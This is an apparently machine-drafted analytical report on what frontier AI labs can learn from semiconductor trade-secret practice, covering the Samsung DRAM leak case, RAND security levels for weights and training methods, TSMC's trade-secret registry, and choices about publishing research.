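# What frontier AI labs can borrow from semiconductor trade-secret protection

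## What chipmakers and AI labs each have to protect

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Semiconductor manufacturers have depended on such secrets for decades. The makers of the most advanced chips, including TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, compete largely on knowing which manufacturing steps to run, in what order and at what settings, so that enough of the finished chips work. Rivals want that knowledge, and so do foreign governments trying to build their own chip industries.

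Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, now face much the same threat. They have to protect both model weights and training methods. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Training methods are the know-how for building and improving models, including architectures, data preparation, training procedures and ways of running the finished model. Chipmakers have had far longer to learn how know-how leaks through staff, suppliers and documents, so their practice is an obvious place for labs to look for help. Labs will have to adapt it, because thieves can copy weights whole, AI staff move between rivals more often than chip engineers do, and AI research grew up in the open, with habits of publication that chip factories never had.

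### The legal tests

The definition of a trade secret is nearly the same across the countries that matter here, because most of them follow Article 39(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. In the text reproduced by Taiwan's intellectual property office, TIPO, the owner must show that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Article 2 of Taiwan's *Trade Secrets Act* (2020), in the English text from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, repeats these three tests almost word for word. The U.S. Code (2021) does too, but adds to the first test that the information must not be "readily ascertainable". A technique that a competent rival could work out from the product by proper means therefore does not qualify, however carefully the owner guards it.

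Owners have the most control over the third test, that they took reasonable measures to protect the information. This is why so many of the chip industry's habits serve two purposes. A locked repository keeps people out, and it is also evidence of reasonable measures if the owner ever has to convince a court. The criminal penalties in the Taiwanese act apply only to information that passes all three tests. A person who steals a trade secret faces up to five years in prison, or between one and ten years if the aim is to use it abroad or in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau.

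Two points of trade-secret law matter more for AI than for chips. First, a combination of publicly known elements can be a secret if the combination itself is not publicly known, according to the trade-secret guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Much of what goes into training a model is in published papers, so a lab will often have to claim the combination as its secret. Second, facts that an employee has merely memorised can still be trade secrets, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, although the instruction deals separately with the employee's personal skills. It is not obvious where a researcher's skill ends and the employer's secret begins, and this is probably harder to settle for someone who designs training runs than for someone who knows the temperature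 of a furnace.

Chipmakers could patent their recipes instead, and they already patent a great deal. TSMC filed 562 invention patent applications in one quarter of 2025, the most of any domestic applicant in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Leak Case* (2025), yet it relies mainly on secrecy. A patent lasts 20 years, and in return the applicant must publish the invention. IPPT's legal reference page *Trade Secrets* notes that a manufacturing method requires an enabling disclosure, which is a description good enough for others to carry the method out. Patents therefore suit recipes poorly. A rival could follow the published steps inside a closed factory, and the patent holder would struggle to prove it because gas flows and timings leave little trace in the finished chip. Copying a new transistor structure is easier to prove, because its inventor can buy the rival's chip, cut it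 open and look. Chipmakers therefore tend to patent what a competitor could see anyway and keep their manufacturing methods secret.

### The process recipe

A process recipe is the ordered set of steps, settings and materials a factory uses to make a given kind of chip. Outsiders almost never see one, and the most detailed public description comes from a criminal case. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the alleged transfer of a Samsung process to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. According to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, the central document was the "Process Recipe Plan", which described the equipment and the parameters engineers enter into it. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* mentions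 gas flow ratios and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a factory print patterns on silicon.

A chipmaking process can be short enough to copy by hand. Prosecutors allege that a researcher copied about 600 steps of a Samsung process onto 12 handwritten pages over several days, according to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*. The researcher apparently expected Samsung's security staff to notice copied files or photographs, and used a notebook that Samsung had issued. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) developing the process, according to TechSpot's *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology leak to China*.

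The case also suggests that knowledge of a recipe must extend well beyond a few executives, since the alleged copyist worked in the DRAM development department and could evidently read across hundreds of steps. Anyone can buy a Samsung memory chip and dissect it, but if the prosecutors are right, CXMT's recruits still went to considerable trouble to obtain the notes. This suggests, though only indirectly, that dissection does not reveal enough for outsiders to infer the recipe.

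CXMT needed more than the twelve pages of settings to make a memory chip. It had a factory, backed by 2.6 trillion won from a Chinese local government, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China*. It also had people who could interpret the settings. TechSpot describes one of the accused as a former Samsung executive who went on to head development at CXMT. The notes were later used to reconstruct the manufacturing process, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. By the prosecutors' account, CXMT avoided much of the trial and error that a new generation of DRAM normally requires. In October 2026 an appeals court sentenced one former Samsung employee accused of passing DRAM technology to CXMT to five years in prison, down from seven at trial, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

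### The weights file

A frontier model's weights are too large to copy by hand. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND put their size in the terabytes and expected it to grow. From the second of its five security levels upward, RAND's benchmark calls for labs to keep weights on servers and off laptops and other local devices. Copies may still exist in several places, since a lab needs the weights for training, research, internal use and its public service, and sometimes installs them on a customer's machines.

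Very few people need to read the file of weights. Thousands of employees and millions of customers may use a model, but they send it text and get text back, and most uses do not require open-ended access to the weights. An outsider also cannot simply deduce the weights from the model's answers. The nearest substitute is distillation, which transfers some of a model's ability by training another model on its outputs. The experts RAND consulted agreed mainly that it was very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

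Weights differ most from a recipe in what the thief must add, because using them doesn't require building a factory or poaching a team of experienced engineers. RAND listed two requirements, the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture, which is the model's structure before training, from the stolen file. RAND then estimated the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures describe the models of 2023, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one is why weights attract thieves.

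Chipmaking has no real counterpart to an AI model's weights file. Anyone who obtains the file can make as many copies as they have storage for, each as good as the original. A chipmaker sells its finished product to anyone, and a buyer who takes the chip apart still cannot make a second one.

### Training methods

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest treatment of methods, and extends RAND's earlier analysis of weights to know-how. "Algorithmic insights" is its term for what this report calls training methods. They include techniques used before and during training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. They also include techniques for improving a trained model, such as learning from human ratings of its answers, and for running it more cheaply or getting better output from it. The definition excludes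 raw data and the weights themselves.

A method's size, access and medium affect how hard it is to protect. A method can be as small as a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences or as large as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Smaller methods are harder to protect because one person can memorize the idea and leave with it. Access is the number of people who need the method to do their jobs, which may be a small research group or may include engineers and IT staff across the company. Medium is the form the method takes, such as code, design documents, slides for management, or knowledge in someone's head. A single training recipe often exists in all of these forms at once, so securing the code does not stop the method from leaking through conversation.

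Observability, the fourth property, is how much an outsider can infer. Benchmark results, response times and outputs may partly reveal a model's architecture. Once models that reason at length before answering were on sale, the idea was plain to everyone, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Chip recipes seem to be mostly hidden, while training methods range from obvious to hidden.

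How much a thief would want the method also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the method works on other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which is until a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently, whichever happens first. Some methods reportedly give an advantage for only weeks, and others for years.

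Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. By a rough calculation, if a thief is *m* months behind the leader in methods and steals everything needed to catch up, the theft is equivalent to multiplying the thief's computing power by about 2^(*m*/8). That is a doubling for a lag of eight months and a factor of eight for a lag of two years. The estimate is an average over a period when researchers published most of what they found, and it doesn't measure the value of any single technique. But it shows why a lag that would seem trivial in the life of a chip factory can matter in AI. Samsung's recipe took five years to develop, and a rival starting from nothing might need about as long, so a recipe can be worth protecting for a long time.

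The RAND study finds that a method's value does not predict how hard it is to guard. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is a compact idea that someone could learn by overhearing a phone call. A better training method is also useful to a thief for longer than a single model's weights, because it improves every model the thief builds afterwards.

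A thief needs computers, data and capable engineers to use a stolen method. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has been cited as an example of how much good methods can achieve with limited computing power. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A thief without these resources might still sell the method to someone who has them.

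In most respects, a training method is more like a chipmaker's process recipe than a weights file is. Both are know-how that can be short enough to write down or remember, and both require expensive facilities and skilled people to produce anything. The likeness is imperfect because a chip factory is harder to obtain than rented computers, and because a recipe is a long list of exact settings, while the most valuable training methods may be a single idea. Protecting the methods also requires protecting the weights, since access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

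### Attackers and security levels

How much protection these assets need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND uses the same scale of five attacker levels, which it calls operational capacities, in both of its studies. Each level describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Attacker level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
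| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
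| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, with state support | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A security level is the set of protections that should stop the category of attacker with the same number. RAND says a system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but for level 5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. The scale has a 2024 version for weights and a 2026 version for methods, which adds to the first. A lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and only level 2 on methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice and cost little, level 3 begins to interfere with people's work, and levels 4 and 5 change how an organisation works.

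Level 3 includes both ten-person criminal gangs and insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access. RAND groups the two because defending against them costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. The alleged notebook copying at Samsung would count as a level 3 attack if the researcher acted alone, but as part of a level 4 operation if a foreign intelligence service had planned and paid for it.

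The 2026 study rests on expert judgement. Twenty specialists contributed to a workshop in May 2025, ten in person in San Francisco and ten in their own time, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. Participants judged, yes or no, whether attackers could use each route and whether a defence could blunt it. The researchers pooled the answers into five-point scores, then compared attackers' apparent strength with that of the defences to find where a draft security level was too weak or too strong. Of the 44 attack routes in the final catalogue, 38 come from the weights study. The other six are new because attackers can get a method in ways they cannot get a terabyte file, such as drawing it out of a researcher in conversation or reading it over someone's shoulder.

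A panel like this can extend a list of dangers and rank them roughly. It cannot estimate the rate of theft, because a high score shows only that many of the experts thought a route was feasible. Real cases provide a limited check because the known ones are a skewed sample. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted for the 2024 study said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. That study drew on 32 interviews, and levels 1 to 3 are better supported than levels 4 and 5 because its experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states.

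RAND lists four participants in its 2026 panel with expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how a secret might leak than how much a restriction would slow research. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence, such as bribery, planted job candidates and loose talk, are primary risks, but they disagreed about whether the more burdensome protections are worth the disruption to research. Those with a background in intelligence valued soundproofed and shielded rooms more than those from conventional cybersecurity did. The chip industry's experience supports the concern about human risk, since the leak at Samsung, according to prosecutors, required no hacking.

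| | Process recipe | Weights file | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Hundreds of steps; about 600 fitted on 12 handwritten pages | Terabytes | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Where it sits | Documents, machine settings, engineers' memories | Servers | Code, documents, messages, slides, researchers' memories |
| Who must know it | Development and process engineers | Very few; most users never read the file | From a small team to much of the technical staff |
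| Can outsiders infer it? | Little, from the finished chip | Not directly; distillation transfers some ability | Sometimes, from outputs, speed and benchmark results |
| What a thief also needs | A factory and experienced engineers | Computers to run the model | Computers, data and research talent |
| Shelf life | Years | Until better models are widely available | Weeks to years |

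## Recording secrets in a registry

A lab borrowing from chipmakers should probably start with a trade-secret registry, an internal record of the company's secrets, who created them and when, and who may see them. The later practices depend on it because managers cannot restrict access to a training method, or decide whether to publish it, until someone has recorded that it exists. TIPO's *營業秘密保護實務教戰手冊 3.0* (2022), a handbook for Taiwanese companies, likewise puts listing, grading and labelling secrets before its advice on staff, files and buildings.

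TSMC has run a registry since 2013, and about 20 other Taiwanese firms have adopted its system. Such a system is rare among global companies, according to Jeanne Wang, a partner at a Taipei law firm quoted in Lee's August 2025 Reuters interview, *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says*.

### How TSMC's system works

The legal department runs the system, and engineers register their useful discoveries in it directly. According to TSMC, the software has also sent reminders to developers and answered routine questions through a chatbot since 2019.

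TSMC calls the entries "formatted records" and gives templates of the form to suppliers that want their own registry. It credits inventors by name, picks out promising departments, counts entries by year and uses software to extract technical features from the text, so an entry must contain at least the creators' names, their department, a date and a description of the technique. Ideas that save energy or water go into a separate "green" section.

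Lee reported that the registry is linked to TSMC's personnel and IT platforms, and that the company uses it to monitor projects and track joint development with outside partners. The personnel link connects a secret to people who have signed confidentiality contracts. If partners later disagree about who brought what to a joint project, an entry dated before the project began is good evidence. By 2018 the system also included a way to assign a value to each secret, according to TSMC's *A Record High of Over 8,800 Trade Secrets Registered*.

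Experts review the better entries, and once a year TSMC gives Golden Trade Secret Awards to those it thinks have done most for its competitiveness. In 2025 it made 568 awards to 2,315 inventors, according to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*. Its chief executive has presented awards, supervisors have handed them out at factory staff meetings, and the legal department has asked winning teams to make films and posters about their work. The awards give engineers some recognition for ideas that will never appear in a journal. AI labs should notice this, since their researchers are used to getting credit by publishing.

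Since 2023 TSMC has added software that analyzes the entries. The earliest tool scores the novelty of each entry and the inventiveness of its author, and identifies people who seem promising but have never won an award. According to TSMC, factory directors help choose among them, and a colleague who has won more than two awards coaches each person chosen one-to-one. By 2025 the scheme had coached 120 people, and 22 of them (18%) later won an award, according to TSMC (2026). TSMC had picked these people because they looked likely to succeed, so the figure can't show how much the coaching helped.

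In 2024 TSMC combined eleven in-house systems into one management centre. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists four new ones: a tool for monitoring and matching secrets, an index of how innovative entries are, a better reminder system and an app. TSMC also lists "misappropriation prevention and monitoring" among the centre's services, but gives no example of the software detecting a theft.

In 2026, TSMC added a language model that it had trained on award-winning entries and connected to a search tool. The model ranks entries, explains its rankings, suggests angles the author had not considered and gives the award committee a list of candidates. A model trained on past winners will tend to favour entries that resemble them, so the committee would benefit from reading some low-ranked entries too.

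### What the numbers show

TSMC had 475,462 registered secrets at the end of 2024 and 656,387 at the end of 2025, according to its annual reports. The registry grew by about 181,000 entries in 2025, or nearly 500 a day. Since the registry began, TSMC has given 3,858 awards, equal to about 0.6% of entries.

The sustainability report has a lower total for the end of 2025, 629,215, and a lower count for the year, 154,595. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 474,620 for the end of 2024, which is within a thousand of the annual report's figure. Almost all of the disagreement therefore concerns what TSMC counted in 2025. It does not change the general picture, which is of very fast growth:

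| Year | Secrets registered | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 8,800 | – |
| 2021 | 60,388 | – |
| 2022 | 78,296 | 30% |
| 2023 | 109,224 | 40% |
| 2024 | 131,173 | 20% |
| 2025 | 154,595 (sustainability report); about 181,000 (from annual reports) | 18% or 38% |

Registrations rose more than seventeenfold between 2018 and 2025, probably more because TSMC's engineers got used to writing their ideas down, and the company pushed them to, than because they had more good ideas. In 2018 the company had a target for registrations and gave an executive award for "effective approaches to increase the registration number".

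The timing within 2025 is also odd. TSMC's associate general counsel, Fortune Hsieh, told Reuters that the total had passed 610,000 by the end of July. That implies about 19,000 new entries a month from January to July and, using the higher of the two year-end totals, at most about 9,000 a month for the rest of the year. Either a summer deadline for award entries or a change in what TSMC counts could explain the drop.

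These figures show that people use the registry, but not that it prevents theft. Registering a secret does not stop an engineer from copying it, and the registry was already twelve years old when the 2-nanometre leak that TrendForce (2025) described came to light.

A registry this large takes a lot of labour. If an entry takes half an hour to write, which is only a guess, 181,000 entries take about 90,000 hours, or a year's work for some 50 people, not counting expert review. A lab would need far fewer entries. Three hundred a year, at two hours each for writing and periodic review, would take 600 hours, about a third of one person's year. It would be harder to get the cooperation of researchers who regard filling in forms for the legal department as a waste of time.

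### What a registry does in court

A company does not have to register a secret to own it, and the legal tests are the same either way. A registry is useful as evidence of facts that the owner would otherwise have to reconstruct from old emails and people's memories.

Date and authorship are the simplest of these. If a former employee claims that the idea came later or from the new employer, an entry from two years earlier with three names on it is hard to explain away. Wang told Reuters that a registry makes it easier to present evidence in a dispute, because a company without one has to spend a lot of effort finding the information.

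The registry also helps show that the owner took reasonable measures, but only alongside other precautions. Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *115年度刑營秘聲字第7號*, an order from April 2026, summarises TSMC's argument in a criminal case over its 0.13-micron process for power-management chips. TSMC pointed to strict controls on its offices and on remote connections to its servers, and to the confidentiality contracts its employees sign. These measures restrict access or require confidentiality. If a registry marks a file "top secret" but the whole company can open it, the entry would help the defendant more than the owner.

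To enforce a trade secret, an owner also has to describe what was taken, which reveals the secret to some extent. In a 2024 case, TSMC named in court the materials and thickness of a protective layer, the ingredients and settings of a cleaning solution, and the quality indicators of individual factories, according to a February 2025 order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, *114年度刑營秘聲字第6號*. The order barred the defence lawyer from using the files outside the case or showing them to anyone not under the same restriction. An owner needs an order of this kind before it reveals its secret.

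In the United States, how early a trade-secret owner must specify its secrets depends on which law it sues under. California's trade-secret statute requires a plaintiff to identify its secrets "with reasonable particularity" before discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents to the other. White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California* explains that a plaintiff may instead sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. Many federal judges in California used to apply the state's rule to federal claims too.

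The Ninth Circuit appeals court ended that practice on 12 August 2025 in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*, a dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies. The trial judge had ordered Quintara to identify its secrets before discovery, found its list too vague and struck out all but two of them. After Quintara lost at trial, the appeals court reversed the order striking the secrets, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Apply California's Reasonable Particularity Requirement*.

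Federal plaintiffs must still eventually describe the secret with "sufficient particularity" to separate it from general knowledge in the trade and from the special knowledge of people skilled in it, according to IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025). Courts will usually decide whether they have at summary judgment, when a judge rules on the evidence without a trial, or at trial, according to Cooley's *Impact of Ninth Circuit’s Recent Decision in Federal Trade Secret Cases* (2025).

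For a lab in San Francisco, *Quintara* makes a registry a little less urgent, since the lab can now bring a federal claim first and refine its list of secrets as documents come in. But a list written after the plaintiff has seen the defendant's files looks tailored to them, a problem that a list from before the dispute avoids. A registry entry that says only "our data-cleaning pipeline" would fail the test, while one that states what the published literature already contains, and then what the lab does differently, has a good chance of passing. This matters most for a secret that combines published techniques. Baake (2026) notes in *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem* that courts increasingly have to decide whether AI models and algorithms can be trade secrets at all.

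A registry can also hurt its owner. If the stolen method is missing from it, the defendant will ask why a company that registers everything important left this method out. A lab should therefore state in its policy that the registry is incomplete and that unregistered information may still be secret.

### A registry for a lab

TSMC's form would need changes to suit training methods, some of which are so short that an entry's title could reveal them. The six properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe a method, from size to shelf life, make good fields. The medium field should list every medium that holds the method and where each one is.

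Each entry also needs a sensitivity class, a review date, a list of the people and systems with access, and an owner, the person responsible for it who can say whether it is still secret and useful. The access list should be a live link to the software that grants access, since a typed copy will be wrong within weeks. At security level 2, RAND's benchmark for methods already calls for a list of authorised people for each compartment. Level 3 adds formal sensitivity classes and confidentiality agreements specific to each compartment, so a lab aiming for that level would be collecting most of this information anyway.

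Much of the rest can come from experiment logs. Labs' training software can record which code ran, with what settings, who started it and how the model scored. Registry software could draft an entry whenever a change passes some threshold, such as being adopted in the main training run, and the person responsible would then correct and approve the draft. That way, a lab wouldn't have to rely on engineers to notice that they have invented something, as TSMC does.

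The registry should not contain the secret itself. The full description belongs in a sealed file inside the method's compartment, and the registry holds a pointer to that file and the file's fingerprint. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string computed from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 64 characters whatever the file's length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and the standard is designed to make it infeasible to reconstruct the file from the string.

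There is a catch for very short secrets. Suppose the sealed file contains six settings in a standard format, each with 20 plausible values. There are then 20⁶, or 64 million, possible files, and a thief with an ordinary computer could compute the fingerprint of every one in minutes and see which matched. The remedy is to put a long random number *r* in the file with the method *m*, so that the registry holds

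fingerprint = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash function. Without *r* the thief can no longer test guesses.

An outside timestamping service then signs the fingerprint with the time. The service never receives the file, and the lab cannot backdate an entry because it does not control the service. The signature proves that this exact file existed by that date, but not who wrote it or that the method works, so the lab also needs the logs. The lab must keep the sealed file unaltered, because after any edit it will no longer match the fingerprint.

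A registry entry for a hypothetical method that changes the order of a model's training data might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number and codename | TM-0412, "Larch" |
| Public-level description | A change to data handling during initial training |
| Creators | Two named researchers; one AI agent, with its model version and log numbers |
| First successful run; date registered | 3 March 2026; 5 March 2026 |
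| Owner | Head of training data |
| Who has access | 14 people and two automated systems (live list) |
| Sensitivity class | 3 of 4: named people only |
| Forms and locations | Code in a restricted repository; one design note; one slide deck |
| Size | About 300 lines of code; the main idea fits in two sentences |
| Can outsiders infer it? | Probably not from the model's answers |
| Transferability | High; worked on three sizes of model |
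| Evidence of value | 10% less computing power for the same test score, in three runs |
| Contracts | Compartment agreement signed by all 14; no outside partner |
| Expected shelf life; next review | Nine months; 5 June 2026 |
| Status | Secret; decision on publication due at review |
| Sealed file | Pointer, fingerprint and outside timestamp |

The sealed file for Larch would contain the rule for scoring documents, the point in training at which the reordering begins, the exact settings and the random number. It would also contain a paragraph explaining how Larch differs from the nearest published methods, written to address the federal test. If the lab sued, it would open the file under a protective order, recompute the fingerprint and show that it matched the one from March 2026.

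The codename and the bland description are deliberate, because a title like "Reorder data by difficulty in the last fifth of training" would be more useful to colleagues but would also reveal most of the idea to anyone who read it.

An entry for model weights is simpler. It needs the file's fingerprint, the location of every authorised copy and the person responsible for each. The fingerprint will identify an exact copy that turns up elsewhere, but a thief can easily avoid a match by training the model further, which changes the file and therefore its fingerprint.

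### How registries fail

A list of a company's best secrets could itself be stolen. When Reuters raised this with Hsieh, he said that TSMC had planned for security from the start, and that hackers would be unable to read anything they took because archived files are automatically encrypted. Encryption protects well against a thief who copies the storage, but it does little against an insider, or someone using an insider's password, because the system decrypts entries for people with permission to read them.

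Keeping the methods in separate sealed files limits the damage if the registry is stolen, but the registry itself is still useful to a thief. Larch's entry shows that the method is valuable and who understands it, so a rival could use it to decide whom to recruit. A lab should therefore split the registry by compartment, so that researchers see only their own entries and only a few people can search all of it. It should watch for accounts that search widely, open entries unrelated to the user's work or export entries in bulk. Decoy entries can help, since no honest employee has a reason to open them, but the lab should keep a separate signed record of which entries are false. Otherwise a defence lawyer will use the decoys to cast doubt on the genuine entries.

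Copying TSMC's newest tool unchanged would be risky for a lab. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, so a model trained on the best entries may contain secrets from many compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier AI companies already worry about internal AI tools showing restricted information to people who lack permission to see it. RAND's level 2 benchmark includes controls on using methods as training data. A ranking tool that reads only the registry's ordinary fields would be safer but probably not as good.

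Trivial entries are a slower problem. Some people with a target will meet it by splitting one idea into five. At TSMC, awards in 2025 were only about 0.3% or 0.4% of that year's registrations, depending on the count used, compared with 0.6% over the registry's life, so the number of entries has grown faster than the number TSMC considers outstanding. This doesn't prove that the added entries are trivial, because an award compares entries with one another, and in a process of hundreds of steps a dull setting may still be worth hiding. Better warning signs are a rush of entries before a deadline, near-duplicates from one team, and entries that nobody opens again.

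Too many trivial entries weaken the whole registry, because employees stop taking the labels seriously and a court may too. In an article by TSMC, Hsieh advised companies starting out to begin with the must-haves and expand later. A lab could go further and set no target for the number of entries. Each quarter, reviewers could take a random sample of entries and ask whether a competitor would pay for each one.

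AI entries also go out of date faster than chip entries. TSMC was in court in 2026 over a 0.13-micron process, a generation it introduced more than twenty years ago and for which it released its latest design kit in 2024. At the average rate of progress RAND cites, a halving of computing power every eight months, Larch's 10% saving equals about five weeks' work for the field:

8 × log₂(1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.2 months

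Larch may still have value after five weeks, since savings from different methods can add up, but an annual review is too slow. Software can catch most stale entries by checking whether the linked code still runs in the current training process and whether anyone on the access list has left. A person has to check whether a rival has published the idea. If one has, the lab should mark the secret as expired and record the date. It should never delete the entry, because it may still need it to prove what a former employee took while the method was secret.

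Authorship is the difficulty that chipmakers have least experience with. If an AI agent proposed Larch, ran the tests and wrote the code, the two researchers on the entry may have done little more than set the task and read the result. This matters less for ownership than it would with a patent, because US trade-secret law bases ownership on rightful title to the information and doesn't require a named human inventor. It matters a good deal for evidence, because someone has to explain to a court what the method is and how the lab arrived at it, and lawyers can't easily question a log as they would a witness. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company's contract terms may affect who owns the result. An agent with access to several compartments may also have combined their contents, in which case Larch's list of 14 people is a poor guide to who could have known the parts.

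In a lab's registry, this would show up as entries that the named creators cannot explain, or as the same method listed under three codenames because three agents found it separately. The practical remedy is to require a human sponsor who has read the work and can defend it, and to keep the agent's instructions and logs with the sealed file. If the lab's own agents keep rediscovering a method, a rival's agents will probably find it soon, so its owner should lower the estimate of how long it will stay secret.

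## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Once a finding is in the registry, someone has to decide whether to publish it. Chipmakers publish more than their reputation for secrecy suggests. TSMC, which describes patents and trade secrets as "dual tracks", had filed more than 114,000 patent applications worldwide by the end of 2025 and received almost 79,000 patents. In 2025 it filed about 9,600 applications, while its engineers registered at least 16 times as many trade secrets.

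TSMC uses its patents for defence and to bargain for cross-licences, in which two companies let each other use their patents. An AI lab would get less out of patents. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and at the average pace RAND cites, better methods would cut the computing power needed for a given result almost fivefold in that time. A patent on a training method would also be as hard to enforce as one on a process recipe. For most training methods, then, a lab's real choice is between publishing a paper and keeping the method secret.

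### What a chip paper reveals

Chipmakers, like AI labs, publish papers. In December 2024 TSMC presented its 2-nanometre process at IEDM, a leading conference on transistors and other electronic devices. According to the abstract on the *Logic* page of TSMC's research site, the process offers 15% more speed or 30% less power than the 3-nanometre generation, and more than 1.15 times the density. A block of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, has a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre. The abstract also reports a 1,000-hour reliability test and gives the second half of 2025 as the date for mass production.

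Most of this would help a customer choose a process, but a competitor would learn much less from it. In *IEDM 2025*, Jones (2025) complained that the paper contained no pitches (the distances between repeated features on the chip), no SRAM cell size, and only relative graphs without units. He considered it a marketing paper. The abstract gives none of the process recipe, such as the order of steps, gas flows or temperatures.

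Outsiders can't always work back from a published number to a missing one. A block of SRAM contains memory cells and supporting circuits, so

cell area = (share of the block that is cells) / (cells per unit of area)

For TSMC's 7-nanometre process, Jones knew both the density of the block (25 megabits per square millimetre) and the size of the cell (0.027 square micrometres), so he could work out that cells filled 67.5% of the block. If the share were the same at 2 nanometres, a cell would measure about 0.0178 square micrometres, but Jones found that the share varies between generations. A cell would measure 0.0158 square micrometres if the share were 60% and 0.0197 if it were 75%. These two estimates differ by more than the 15% density gain that TSMC announced for the whole generation.

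Outsiders can still learn some of what a company leaves out of a paper. TSMC showed a graph of power efficiency during its talk but omitted it from the final paper. Jones had kept a copy, and by measuring the bars he calculated a 55% improvement over the 3-nanometre generation, although TSMC had announced 30%. He couldn't explain the discrepancy and thought it might be why TSMC had omitted the graph. Analysts at SemiAnalysis looked at the new tungsten contacts and named the machine that TSMC was "almost certainly" using to make them. Its manufacturer, Applied Materials, had presented its own figures at the same conference a year earlier, so anyone could compare them with TSMC's.

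Some omissions only delay disclosure. A SemiWiki review of TSMC's earlier 3-nanometre papers criticised them for leaving out the critical pitches, which analysts would measure as soon as the chips went on sale and competitors probably knew already.

TSMC seems to be most open about technology that is far from production or well past its peak. In 2025 it published the performance of an experimental carbon-nanotube transistor in real units. It runs research projects with more than 30 institutions abroad, and a separate programme gives university researchers access to its manufacturing processes for their own designs. In 2025 TSMC extended that programme to its 7-nanometre process, three generations behind the 2-nanometre process that entered volume production that year. A lab could do the same by publishing its speculative ideas and the methods it has stopped using. But an AI idea can go from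 speculation to the main training run in a few weeks.

### How labs' rules have changed

AI researchers, by contrast, have traditionally put papers, code and often model weights online for anyone to use, and they have built their careers on this published work. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on it.

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a lab becoming less open. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also became harder to publish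 work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. One researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..." (quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. According to a summary by Joshua Berkowitz, it also argued that under the rules, researchers knew early on which work they could publish, and said that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

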